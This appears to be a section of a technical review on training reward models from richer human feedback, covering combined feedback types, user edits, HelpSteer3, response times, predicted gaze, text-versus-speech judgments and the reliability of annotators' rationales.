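Jeon and colleagues built an example where combining feedback works well. A simulated robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table, and the algorithm started with 1,371 possible rewards. A designer's hand-written reward, which worked in two training settings, ruled out many of them, but some that remained still produced bad movements in new settings. One improved movement and one comparison then eliminated every reward that gave the wrong movement in any of the four settings.

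A broader test had mixed results. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, generated six kinds of feedback from known rewards:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- scores for groups of similar situations
- comparisons between such groups

They used ten simulated environments, including walking, driving and moving objects with a robot arm. For each environment, they trained a separate reward model on about 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback, then trained agents with each reward model.

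No kind of feedback was best in every task. Scores and comparisons for groups of situations generally worked best, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons got worse by a larger amount than those trained on group scores. However, group scores would be harder to collect from people.

The researchers combined the feedback by averaging the six reward models' predictions, and in a second version they gave more weight to the models that were more certain. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a walking task, it was no better than the six models' average performance, and sometimes worse. In preliminary experiments, combining only some of the reward models seemed to work better than using all six.

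A plain average gives a bad reward model as much influence as a good one, whereas the update that Jeon and colleagues proposed gives unreliable feedback less influence through a lower β. Weighting the models by certainty helps only if the bad model is also uncertain, and Metz and colleagues suspect that their uncertainty estimates may have been inaccurate. It is also hard to tell in advance which reward models to leave out, because in their experiments a model whose scores correlated strongly with the true reward did not necessarily produce a better agent.

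### More feedback can make a language model worse

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, combined three kinds of feedback for Vicuna, a seven-billion-parameter language model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 supplied all the feedback, which the researchers turned into preference pairs.

- **Critiques.** GPT-3.5 suggests improvements to Vicuna's answer, and Vicuna revises it. The revision is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one.
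- **Rewrites.** GPT-3.5 improves the answer itself, and its version is the chosen one.
- **Choices.** Vicuna writes two answers and GPT-3.5 picks the better one.

The method, called DAIF, uses only one kind of feedback for each prompt. It measures how uncertain Vicuna is about its answer, using the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Prompts in the lowest third of uncertainty get critiques, those in the middle third get rewrites and those in the highest third get choices. The researchers based this rule on a pilot study of 500 prompts, in which they estimated how much information each kind of feedback would provide.

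Tests of the method used 30,000 training prompts from question answering, dialogue and summarization. The table shows the average scores GPT-4 gave, on a scale from 1 to 5. Vicuna scored 3.23 before this training.

| Training pairs | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques only | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Rewrites only | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| Choices only | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| One random kind for each prompt | 3.69 | 3.69 |
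| All three kinds for every prompt | 3.56 | 3.59 |
| One kind for each prompt, based on uncertainty (DAIF) | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Using all three kinds of feedback for every prompt gave the lowest scores, although this version had three times as many pairs. Mixing the kinds at random was also worse than using choices alone. Combining feedback helped only when the researchers matched the kind of feedback to the prompt's level of uncertainty. They tried all six ways of assigning the three kinds to the three levels, and with DPO, three of the six got lower scores from a reward model than choices alone did.

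Yu and colleagues also used that reward model in the pilot study to estimate the information in each kind of feedback, so its scores are not an independent test of the matching rule. Their human evaluation is better evidence. Six language researchers compared answers to 300 prompts. They preferred the DPO version of DAIF in 51.4 percent of cases and DPO on choices alone in 19.1 percent, and the rest were ties.

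The poor result with all three kinds of feedback is consistent with the worked update, in which each piece of feedback helped or did no harm. DAIF turns everything into pairs, which discards the critiques' words, and its loss treats every pair as equally reliable. A rewrite by GPT-3.5 may also differ from Vicuna's answer in style as well as quality, as in the pairs of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 answers that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested. More such pairs can strengthen a spurious feature.

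### One edit as example, preference and cost

People who use AI to write emails or code often edit the results for their own purposes, so developers get feedback without hiring annotators. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can use the same edit in three ways.

1. **As a demonstration.** The language model learns to imitate the edited answer.
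2. **As a preference.** DPO treats the edited answer as chosen and the original as rejected.
3. **As a cost.** The number of changes shows how far the original was from what the user wanted, and reinforcement learning can try to reduce it.

Imitation and DPO correspond to the two interpretations of an edit in Jeon and colleagues' formula. Imitation treats the edited answer as the user's choice from everything they could have written, while DPO compares it only with the original. The edited answer is a good example to imitate if users fix everything that bothers them. If they fix only part of it, the edited answer is still better than the original but may be a poor example.

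Misra and colleagues prove upper limits on error that reflect this difference. The limit for imitation includes a part that more data can't remove, which is large when the original model is far from the ideal one and users are unlikely to reach the ideal answer in a single edit. The limit for DPO has no such part, but it requires data that cover the relevant answers. It also requires that the ratio of how often users edit answer A into answer B to how often they edit B into A equal the ratio of the probabilities that the ideal model gives to B and A. Under this condition, pairs made from edits follow the Bradley–Terry model, even though the two answers are closely related. This would avoid the problem with edited pairs that Pukdee and colleagues warn about, if real users meet the condition.

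A weakness of the third use is that counting changes measures how much text the user altered, not how much the alterations mattered. Cutting 100 words of harmless padding counts as a larger change than correcting one digit in a medicine dose.

To compare the uses, the researchers had a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters write summaries and emails. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters played the user and edited the answers according to hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. In one version it applied every preference relevant to a text, and in the other only some of them. The researchers trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. They then measured how much a user who applied every preference changed the new answers. The table shows the number of changes relative to the length of the answer, so lower is better.

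| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and imitation in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation did much worse on summaries when the training edits were partial, as the theory predicts. DPO did better than imitation after partial edits in both tasks. For summaries, adding the two losses together worked far better than using either one alone. For emails, the combined loss did no better than DPO after full edits, and about as badly as no training after partial edits. Misra and colleagues suggest that the relative weight of the two losses may have been wrong, because they chose it by how well the model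 predicted held-out edits, which may be a poor guide to how much users will change new answers.

The last method keeps the models trained with imitation, DPO and the combined loss, and chooses one for each new request. It usually picks the model whose answers have needed the fewest changes so far, but tries the others often enough to compare them. The experiments used the number of changes only for this choice, because the researchers thought reinforcement learning on it would be too hard to implement. Switching was never the best method in the table, since some of the 200 test requests went to worse models. But it avoided the largest failures, and was never more than about 0.16 worse than the best method, while DPO was up to 0.87 worse and imitation up to 0.58 worse.

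The results were similar when a different language model played the user during testing. The combined loss beat DPO on emails after full edits (0.24 versus 0.30) but still lost after partial edits (0.40 versus 0.30). Real users may edit less consistently than either simulated user.

### HelpSteer3: people's choices, comments and edits

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains several kinds of human feedback on the same answers. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries provided the feedback. The prompts cover general questions, science, coding and 13 natural languages, and each has answers from two different models. Three to five annotators commented on each answer in 2 to 10 sentences, beginning with a judgment of how helpful it was. Other annotators then edited some of the answers to address the comments. NVIDIA released annotators' choices between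 the two answers separately, as HelpSteer3-Preference.

| Part of the dataset | Size | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments | 81,642 answers | A model that comments on answers |
| Edits that follow the comments | 14,461 answers | A model that edits answers |
| Good edits paired with bad or missing ones | 3,274 answers | A reward model for edits |

For each answer, the researchers kept the three comments that agreed most about how helpful it was. They left out answers that most annotators found perfect, which needed no edits, and answers that most found not helpful at all, which needed a complete rewrite. The edits therefore cover only answers of middling quality.

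Preferences can correct a problem that a model learns from demonstrations, as happened with the editing model. After supervised fine-tuning on people's edits, it returned about 30 percent of answers unchanged, even when the comments described clear problems. People leave most of the text alone when they edit, so a model can predict most of an edited answer by copying the original. To correct this, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs that ranked a good edit above an unchanged answer or an edit that failed to address the comments. After reinforcement learning with that reward model, the editing model no longer returned unchanged answers.

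When the system is in use, one model answers, a second comments on the answer and a third edits it. Wang and colleagues tested the system with two 70-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 family. For the stronger model, it raised the length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 from 57.6 to 62.8 and the score on the more difficult Arena-Hard from 85.0 to 87.0. For the weaker model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 35.0 to 36.9 and the Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 74.8. In a small human evaluation of a version that generated more answers and comments, annotators preferred the edited answer for 16 of 44 prompts and the original for 7, and saw no difference for 21.

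These tests measure whether comments and edits improve answers, not whether they help a reward model identify what people value. They also provide little evidence that editing needs the comments. Wang and colleagues compared two editing models before reinforcement learning, both trained on the same edits but only one given the comments. The model without comments scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (67.4 to 64.4) and lower on Arena-Hard (84.5 to 86.4). Comments may matter more for difficult prompts, as the researchers argue, but the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two Arena-Hard scores overlap.

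The edited answers can also train a model to answer better on the first attempt. Wang and colleagues used the system to write improved answers to about 22,000 prompts and trained other models to imitate them. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 18.3 to 55.5 on Arena-Hard and from 20.9 to 41.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Its answers also became more than two and a half times as long, although people's edits had lengthened answers by only about a tenth on average.

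## Can response times, gaze and speech help?

Rationales, edits and judgments of single features all require extra work from annotators. But how people judge answers can also provide information about their preferences, although it doesn't directly show the reason for a choice. The time someone takes to choose may indicate how strong their preference is, and their eye movements may show which part of an answer influenced them. Developers can also present the same answers as text and as speech to find out whether people's preferences depend on the medium.

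### What decision times reveal

Psychologists often explain choice times with the drift-diffusion model. Someone who compares answers A and B gathers evidence bit by bit. The running total moves up and down at random while drifting towards the answer they value more. If the total reaches an upper threshold a, they choose A, and if it reaches −a, they choose B. The speed of the drift, v, is the difference in value between the two answers, so a strong preference usually leads to a quick decision. The model gives

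P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. When v is 0, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2av, so the drift-diffusion model keeps the usual assumption about choices and adds a prediction about time. The table uses a threshold of 1 and a standard amount of random movement (a variance of 1 per unit of time).

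| Drift | Probability of choosing A | Mean decision time | Standard deviation of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

When a preference is strong, response time tells us more about its strength than the choice does. At drifts of 2 and 3, the person chooses A almost every time, but the mean time is about a third shorter at 3. Single times vary a lot, so telling these two preferences apart still requires repeated judgments. A developer would need roughly 25 judgments of each pair using times, or more than 300 using choices, for the difference between the averages to reach twice its standard error. Choices are more useful for weak preferences, because the choice probability changes considerably between drifts of 0 and 0.5, while the mean time hardly changes.

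If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals v/a, the drift divided by the threshold. For a drift of 2 and a threshold of 1, that is 0.96 / 0.48 = 2. Developers could use such estimates to set soft labels or to weight pairs by preference strength.

However, decision times don't help explain a choice. In the original correctness-and-length pairs, all three weightings give a score difference of 2, which corresponds to a drift of 1, so they predict the same times as well as the same choices.

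### Tests with simulated times

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used decision times in a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly decides what to ask next in order to find the best of several options. They give the example of an online shop whose users skip nearly every product. Skips alone hardly distinguish a product a user mildly dislikes from one the user would never buy, but the user may skip the second faster.

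The tests started from three existing datasets of people's choices and response times, none involving language model answers. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and then simulated that participant's responses to new questions. The algorithm had a fixed amount of time to find the option the participant valued most. It consistently made fewer mistakes when it used both choices and response times than when it used choices alone.

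Li and colleagues also tried using only choices and asking mainly about pairs with weak preferences, where choices are most informative. This did worse, because people take longest to answer such pairs and which pairs these are isn't known in advance.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted the idea to reward models trained on a fixed dataset. Most pairs in such a dataset have only one judgment, so there is no average time for each pair. A second model has to predict the average time t, and its mistakes can distort the rewards. With the threshold at 1, a simple loss would be

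(choice − r × t)²

where r is the predicted drift. If the true drift is 2 and t is 10 percent too high, this loss gives a drift of 1.82, however large the dataset. Sawarni and colleagues instead use

(choice − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

where T is the recorded time and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the drift, for example from choices alone. If r₀ is 1.8, the result is now 1.98. The remaining error is proportional to the error in t multiplied by the error in r₀, so it is small when both estimates are roughly right. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the researchers also prove that the error of learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows much more slowly.

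They tested the method on artificial data and on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts. No people took part. An existing reward model stood in for the person, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the response times. Training with the new loss produced more accurate reward models than training on choices alone. But the simulated people behaved exactly as the method assumes, so the test can't show whether real response times would help. It also didn't include text answers.

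### Limiting differences between people

The drift-diffusion model represents a person's caution as a threshold and the strength of their preference as a drift. An annotator with a threshold of 0.5 and a drift of 1 takes 0.23 time units on average to choose. A more cautious annotator with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 3 takes 0.33. Someone comparing only their raw times would conclude that the first annotator has the stronger preference, although the second annotator's preference is three times as strong.

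To avoid this, the method of Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compares times only within a group, such as the comparisons made by one annotator. It ranks these comparisons from fastest to slowest and ignores the exact times. The reward model then learns to give faster choices larger score differences, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. For two comparisons, with a score difference of s₁ for the faster one and s₂ for the slower one, the probability of the observed ranking is

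e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary tie that always ranks last. This encourages both differences to be positive, which matches the recorded choices. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the probability is 0.49. If the values are swapped, so that the slower choice has the larger difference, it is 0.22. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model would fit the two choices equally well in both cases. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so developers can mix pairs with and without recorded times.

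With simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance using 61 to 83 percent of the data. Shuffling the times made ResponseRank much worse, so the times contained useful information. Its advantage was smallest when the drift-diffusion model generated the times, because those times were the noisiest.

The researchers then used real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared text answers. The researchers ranked each annotator's comparisons separately, taking answer length into account. This version performed poorly, and they concluded that response time was not a useful sign of preference strength in this dataset. The crowdworkers also had to state how strong their preference was, judge separate features and justify their choices, which may have added to the recorded times.

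The same method worked better with other signs of preference strength. Ranking pairs by how much their four annotators agreed raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model. Ranking them by the strength annotators stated raised it by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Of the three studies, only ResponseRank tested recorded times on text, and its gain on text came from ranking by annotator agreement.

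### Long answers and distracted annotators

People comparing answers spend much of their time reading. At 240 words per minute, two answers of 300 words take two and a half minutes to read, while two answers of 100 words take 50 seconds. If the decision takes only a few more seconds, the recorded time mostly reflects the length of the answers. A method that infers weak preferences from slow choices would then treat pairs of long answers as near-ties.

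Li and colleagues assume that each person spends a constant amount of time taking in a question before starting to decide. In their simulations, ignoring this time made little difference. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks this time may depend on the text. Readers may also start to form a preference halfway through an answer, so subtracting an estimated reading time would not isolate the time spent deciding. Spoken answers are somewhat easier to handle because their playing time is known.

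People also speed up with practice. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), participants each rated 20 pairs of answers. For text answers, the time per pair fell by about 16 percent with roughly every six pairs, but the ratings stayed stable. Ranking one person's choices by response time would therefore make the later preferences look stronger. Comparing only choices from the same part of a session would reduce this error.

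An annotator who stops to answer the phone takes longer to choose and so seems undecided. Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's focus varies, and suggest using eye tracking to detect lapses of attention. A very fast choice may indicate a strong preference, or the annotator may have clicked without reading.

### Gaze predicted from the text

When people read, their eyes jump from place to place. The pauses between jumps, called fixations, tend to be longer or more frequent where a text needs more attention. An annotator who returns to a sentence with a wrong date may have rejected the answer because of the date, but one who stopped reading before that sentence must have had another reason.

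Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, introduced GazeReward, which gives a reward model information about gaze. They did not record anyone reading the answers. Instead, they used two existing models that predict how people would read a text, trained on eye-tracking recordings of people reading other English texts. One predicts the total reading time for each token. The other predicts five features:

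- the length of the first fixation
- the time before the eyes move on to the right
- the total reading time
- the number of fixations
- the share of readers who look at the word at all

A small network converts these predictions into the same form as the reward model's representation of the text. GazeReward then either places the converted predictions next to that representation or adds them to it. The table compares the accuracy of reward models without gaze features to their accuracy with the best combination of features and method. The RewardBench results are for models trained on OASST1, a set of conversations written and ranked by volunteers.

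| Base model | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 → 71.5% | 53.3 → 62.4% | 50.9 → 58.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 → 70.2% | 54.7 → 62.3% | 46.9 → 58.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 → 71.0% | 54.1 → 58.7% | 41.2 → 60.5% |

The gains are large, but several of the reward models scored near or below chance without gaze, so it is unclear whether a strong reward model would benefit as much. Picking the best of several combinations also makes the gains look somewhat larger, though nearly all combinations improved accuracy.

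Predicted gaze depends only on the text, so it can't show why a particular annotator made a choice. In the correctness-and-length example, the predictions would be the same whether the annotator cared about correctness or length. They may still help a reward model by showing which words readers usually notice. This is general knowledge about reading, similar to the outside knowledge a language model uses to guess the reason for a choice.

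### Attention around the point of gaze

Readers also take in words next to the one they are looking at. In English, this region extends about 3 or 4 letters to the left of a fixation and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, therefore changed GazeReward so that each token shares its predicted reading time with its neighbors. Before rescaling, a neighbor's share is

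exp(−distance² / (2σ²))

where the distance is in tokens and σ sets how far attention spreads. The method learns separate values of σ for the left and right while it trains the reward model. In the most accurate version on OASST1, they averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. With these values, the token two places to the right gets 85 percent as much weight as the token at the point of gaze, and the token two places to the left gets 4 percent.

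Lee and colleagues compared several ways of spreading the reading time, using Llama 3 8B and OASST1. The first row is the original GazeReward method, which also uses gaze.

| How the predicted reading time is spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 69.23% |
| Evenly over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.18% |
| Bell-shaped, with a fixed left-to-right ratio of 1 to 4 | 71.46% |
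| Bell-shaped, with one learned width for both sides | 74.19% |
| Bell-shaped, with separate learned widths | 74.81% |

Separate widths for the left and right added only 0.6 points, less than the typical variation between training runs. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how widely to spread the reading time, not from copying the lopsided attention of human readers. Spreading may help simply by smoothing out errors in the predictions. Lee and colleagues suggest this smoothing as one reason results also varied less between runs.

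The method also improved accuracy on UltraFeedback, from 65.65 to 74.20 percent, and on HelpSteer2, from 59.48 to 62.64 percent. But on HelpSteer2 the learned spread was wider on the left, the reverse of the pattern in people reading English. Lee and colleagues think the smaller differences between answers in that dataset may have made the widths harder to learn.

Recorded gaze could reveal more about an individual choice, and Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used real eye-tracking data with DPO. But someone may look at a word for a long time because it is wrong, interesting, difficult or just long, so gaze could help locate the reason for a choice in the text without identifying it. Headings and bold type can also attract the eye, and a reward model could learn to favor them, so Lopez-Cardona and colleagues seem too optimistic when they argue that eye tracking avoids the human biases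 found in explicit feedback.

### Privacy

People decide what to write in a rationale, but they have little control over their eye movements or hesitations. Websites can record response times without special equipment, so users may not know that they are giving feedback. A long pause over an answer about illness or debt could reveal a personal concern, even if the user's choice does not.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list privacy, cost and the need for precise equipment among the obstacles to collecting gaze data. They add that predicted gaze raises no privacy concerns in their study. This is because it contains nothing about the person who made the choice, so it also can't clarify that person's reasons.

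Developers can use response times without keeping all the data they collect. ResponseRank uses annotators' identities only to form the groups, so developers can delete them afterwards. Training uses only the order of the times, so developers don't need to keep the exact times either. This protects stored data, but developers would still have to collect the times and should ask for consent.

### The same answers as text and as speech

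Developers of voice assistants often convert text datasets into synthetic speech and assume that the preferences still apply. Broukhim and colleagues tested this assumption with 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two answers. They randomly assigned people to read the answers or hear them in a synthetic voice. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 100, then picked the better of the two or declared a tie. The 94 participants who passed an attention check provided about nine ratings of each answer in each medium.

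The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects differences between the answers instead of differences between raters or chance. For a single rater, it was 0.31 for speech and 0.24 for text. If one rater has a reliability of ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With about nine raters, this gives 0.81 for speech and 0.74 for text. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

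Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce, even though the average ratings were fairly reliable within each medium. They agreed more often on pairs with a clear winner.

Noise probably explains part of the disagreement. If readers and listeners had the same underlying preferences, and the differences between paired answers were as reliable as the ratings themselves, they should have agreed on roughly 78 of the 100 prompts. The expected agreement may well be lower, because the two answers to a prompt are often about equally good, which makes the differences between them less reliable. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a statistical model fitted the ratings significantly better when it allowed the effect of the medium to vary from prompt to prompt. On average, the medium did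 not shift preferences in either direction.

Readers and listeners preferred different answers for 68 percent of the prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35 percent of prompts that stood on their own. When explaining their choices, listeners more often used the words "user" and "help", while readers more often used "detail" and "response". Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners may think more about whether an answer serves the person who asked.

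The medium also affected how strong preferences appeared. When people picked a winner, their ratings of the two answers differed by an average of 41.7 points for text and 27.9 for speech. A 25-point difference may therefore indicate a different strength of preference in each medium, and a cutoff chosen for text could count real preferences between spoken answers as ties.

These results make it risky to treat judgments of text and speech as one preference. The medium is a hidden context, like the annotator's group in the earlier example of divided opinions. Developers could include the medium of each judgment in the reward model's input, or collect preferences in the medium users will use. An answer that works well on a screen may be tedious to listen to, so neither medium gives a truer preference.

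Sharma, Shon and colleagues (2024) found that the medium also changes what people write. Annotators who listened to recordings wrote more selective and more factually consistent summaries than those who read transcripts. Demonstrations may therefore depend on the medium as much as choices do.

Comparing ratings of text and speech could also help separate content from presentation. Listeners can't see headings or bold type, so a preference that disappears in speech may have depended on formatting. Longer answers got higher ratings in both media. The effect was about 40 percent larger for text, although the evidence for this difference was weak. Length may matter less in speech because listeners can't skim a long answer or see its size at a glance. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that judgments of speech might help correct the length bias of reward models trained on text, but they did not test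 this.

The voice also matters. When people picked a winner, the difference between their ratings of the two answers depended on whether they read or heard them. In a smaller follow-up with 30 of the prompts, a more expressive synthetic voice closed about 61 percent of this gap between text and speech. That voice also differed in speaker and speed, so expressiveness may not be the cause. The participants were all in the United States, the prompts were harmless, and language models had written the answers to be read. Answers written for listening and spoken by a person could produce different preferences.

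## How far can the added signals be trusted, and are they worth their cost?

When annotators explain a choice or judge single features, they help a developer only if they know what led to their choice. Psychologists have questioned for decades whether people know this, and a recent experiment tested it with answers from language models.

### Do people know why they chose?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

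In another experiment, students read an excerpt from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib from some versions made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86 percent of those who had read the description believed it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgments using a theory of what would plausibly cause them, and rarely observe the actual causes. Their reports are therefore accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

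If that is right, annotators should be fairly reliable about obvious mistakes in an answer but much less reliable about its length, formatting or position on the screen. Their rationales would tend to leave out the spurious features that developers most need to find.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that position may have been only one of several causes, and that some people may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish. The results also don't rule out accurate reports in other conditions, such as after coaching. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is what people can introspect about. A shopper might correctly remember comparing the fabrics without knowing that position determined the choice. Even if this objection is right, a developer couldn't learn from the shopper's report which feature caused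 the choice.

Developers may not always need to know why an annotator preferred a response. An annotator who was swayed by length but writes "because it is correct" may still be stating the standard that the model should follow. In that case, the rationale is good evidence of what to reward, even though it is poor evidence of what caused the choice.

### Explaining a choice that nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13 percent. Even counting those who said afterwards that they had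 noticed, participants detected at most 26 percent of the swaps. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

People explained their choices with as much confidence and detail when the photographs had been swapped as when they hadn't. Some cited features found only in the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others held a photograph of a solemn woman and said they had chosen her because she smiled. An explanation can therefore contain real information about the original choice even when the person has missed the swap.

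In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs. After four of the choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. Participants objected to only 9 percent of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus, but then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it claims that Lucifer is a planet.

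Several details made the swaps easy to miss or ignore. The page showed only one answer, without a label. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1 percent of the time, so many pairs were probably near-ties. About 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, but some did so only in a questionnaire afterwards, so those who said nothing during the task may still have noticed.

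Wu's experiment is more relevant to rationales than to preference labels, although Wu presents the result as a threat to the labels. The swaps came after the choices, and ordinary data collection has no such step. The experiment shows that people can write a convincing reason for a choice they did not make, and that asking for a justification won't reliably catch a wrong click. Wu suggests, among other remedies, having annotators state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this.

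### Do explanations match the answers?

Movva and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in the Community Alignment dataset, where some annotators explained their choices. Their automatic method for finding features never used these explanations. A language model checked 5,000 pairs and found that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features 60.4 percent of the time. With four random inactive features, the rate was 33.3 percent. If unrelated explanations match by chance a third of the time, about 40 percent of all explanations match for some other reason.

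The comparison shows that annotators often describe real differences between the answers, which is useful, but not that those differences caused their choices. An annotator who invents a reason afterwards can also name a real difference. To test the reason, a developer could change only the feature the annotator named and have the annotator choose again.

### What is an unreliable reason worth?

The combined update in the earlier example assumed that annotators cite correctness with probability 0.9 if they care only about correctness, 0.1 if they care only about length, and 0.5 if they care about both. The table compares this assumption with two less favorable cases. In the second column, the one rationale is assumed to cite correctness. In the third, annotators are assumed to care only about correctness and to cite it as often as the stated probability implies.

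| Probability of citing correctness (correctness only, length only, both) | Belief in correctness only after one rationale | After ten typical rationales | Typical number needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 8 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | about 150 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | no number is enough |

With probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, a rationale raises the belief only from 0.33 to 0.40. Developers can make up for random errors by collecting more rationales, though they may need almost 20 times as many. More rationales don't help when everyone cites correctness regardless of what they care about, the kind of error Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts. In that case, an algorithm that wrongly used the probabilities in the top row would assign a probability of 98 percent to the correctness-only weighting after ten rationales, even if people had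 made every choice by length.

Developers can measure this kind of error by controlling a possible influence. For example, they could randomize which answer appears on the left, estimate how much position affects the choices, and count how often annotators mention position. They can also combine rationales with feedback that depends less on self-knowledge. Adding the edit from the earlier example to the less reliable rationale raises the belief from 0.40 to 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the more reliable rationale.

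### Reasons written by models

Language models wrote many of the rationales in the experiments on richer feedback, usually after seeing which answer the annotator had chosen. Such a model has only the prompt, the two answers and the choice to work from. In the example, all three weightings make the choice equally probable, so they also make any rationale derived from it equally probable, and the belief stays at 0.33. Like a guessed feature, such a rationale can still improve training through the model's general knowledge, but it adds no evidence about the annotator.

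Models may also justify whatever choice they believe was made. Wu had 15 language models choose between answers and explain their choices, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. When the models had given their choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim in 51.7 percent of cases, up from 1.5 percent, and three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it. These four models had apparently relied on their earlier explanation to spot the mistake. A model that explains someone else's choice has no earlier explanation to check. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

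Human-written critiques contain information that models miss. When Wang and colleagues had models judge whether 49 critiques were sound or flawed, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73 percent correctly by itself and 92 percent when it compared them with a person's critique of the same answers. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 27 to 73 percent. The sample is small, but every model tested improved. In a separate test on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, two reward models with seven and eight billion parameters were more accurate when training rewarded agreement with human critiques as well as correct verdicts.

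*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, measured what human explanations add to choices and scores in HelpSteer3. An individual annotator's choice already contained most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and explanations added little. But explanations did help predict the strength of a preference, adding 0.89 bits of information on average. When the researchers shuffled the explanations among annotators, this gain fell to about zero. Since the same person wrote the explanation and gave the score, some of the gain may come from phrases that restate the score.

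The reason for a choice improves predictions only for pairs in which the features conflict, so words may still resolve the ambiguity despite the weak result on majority choices.

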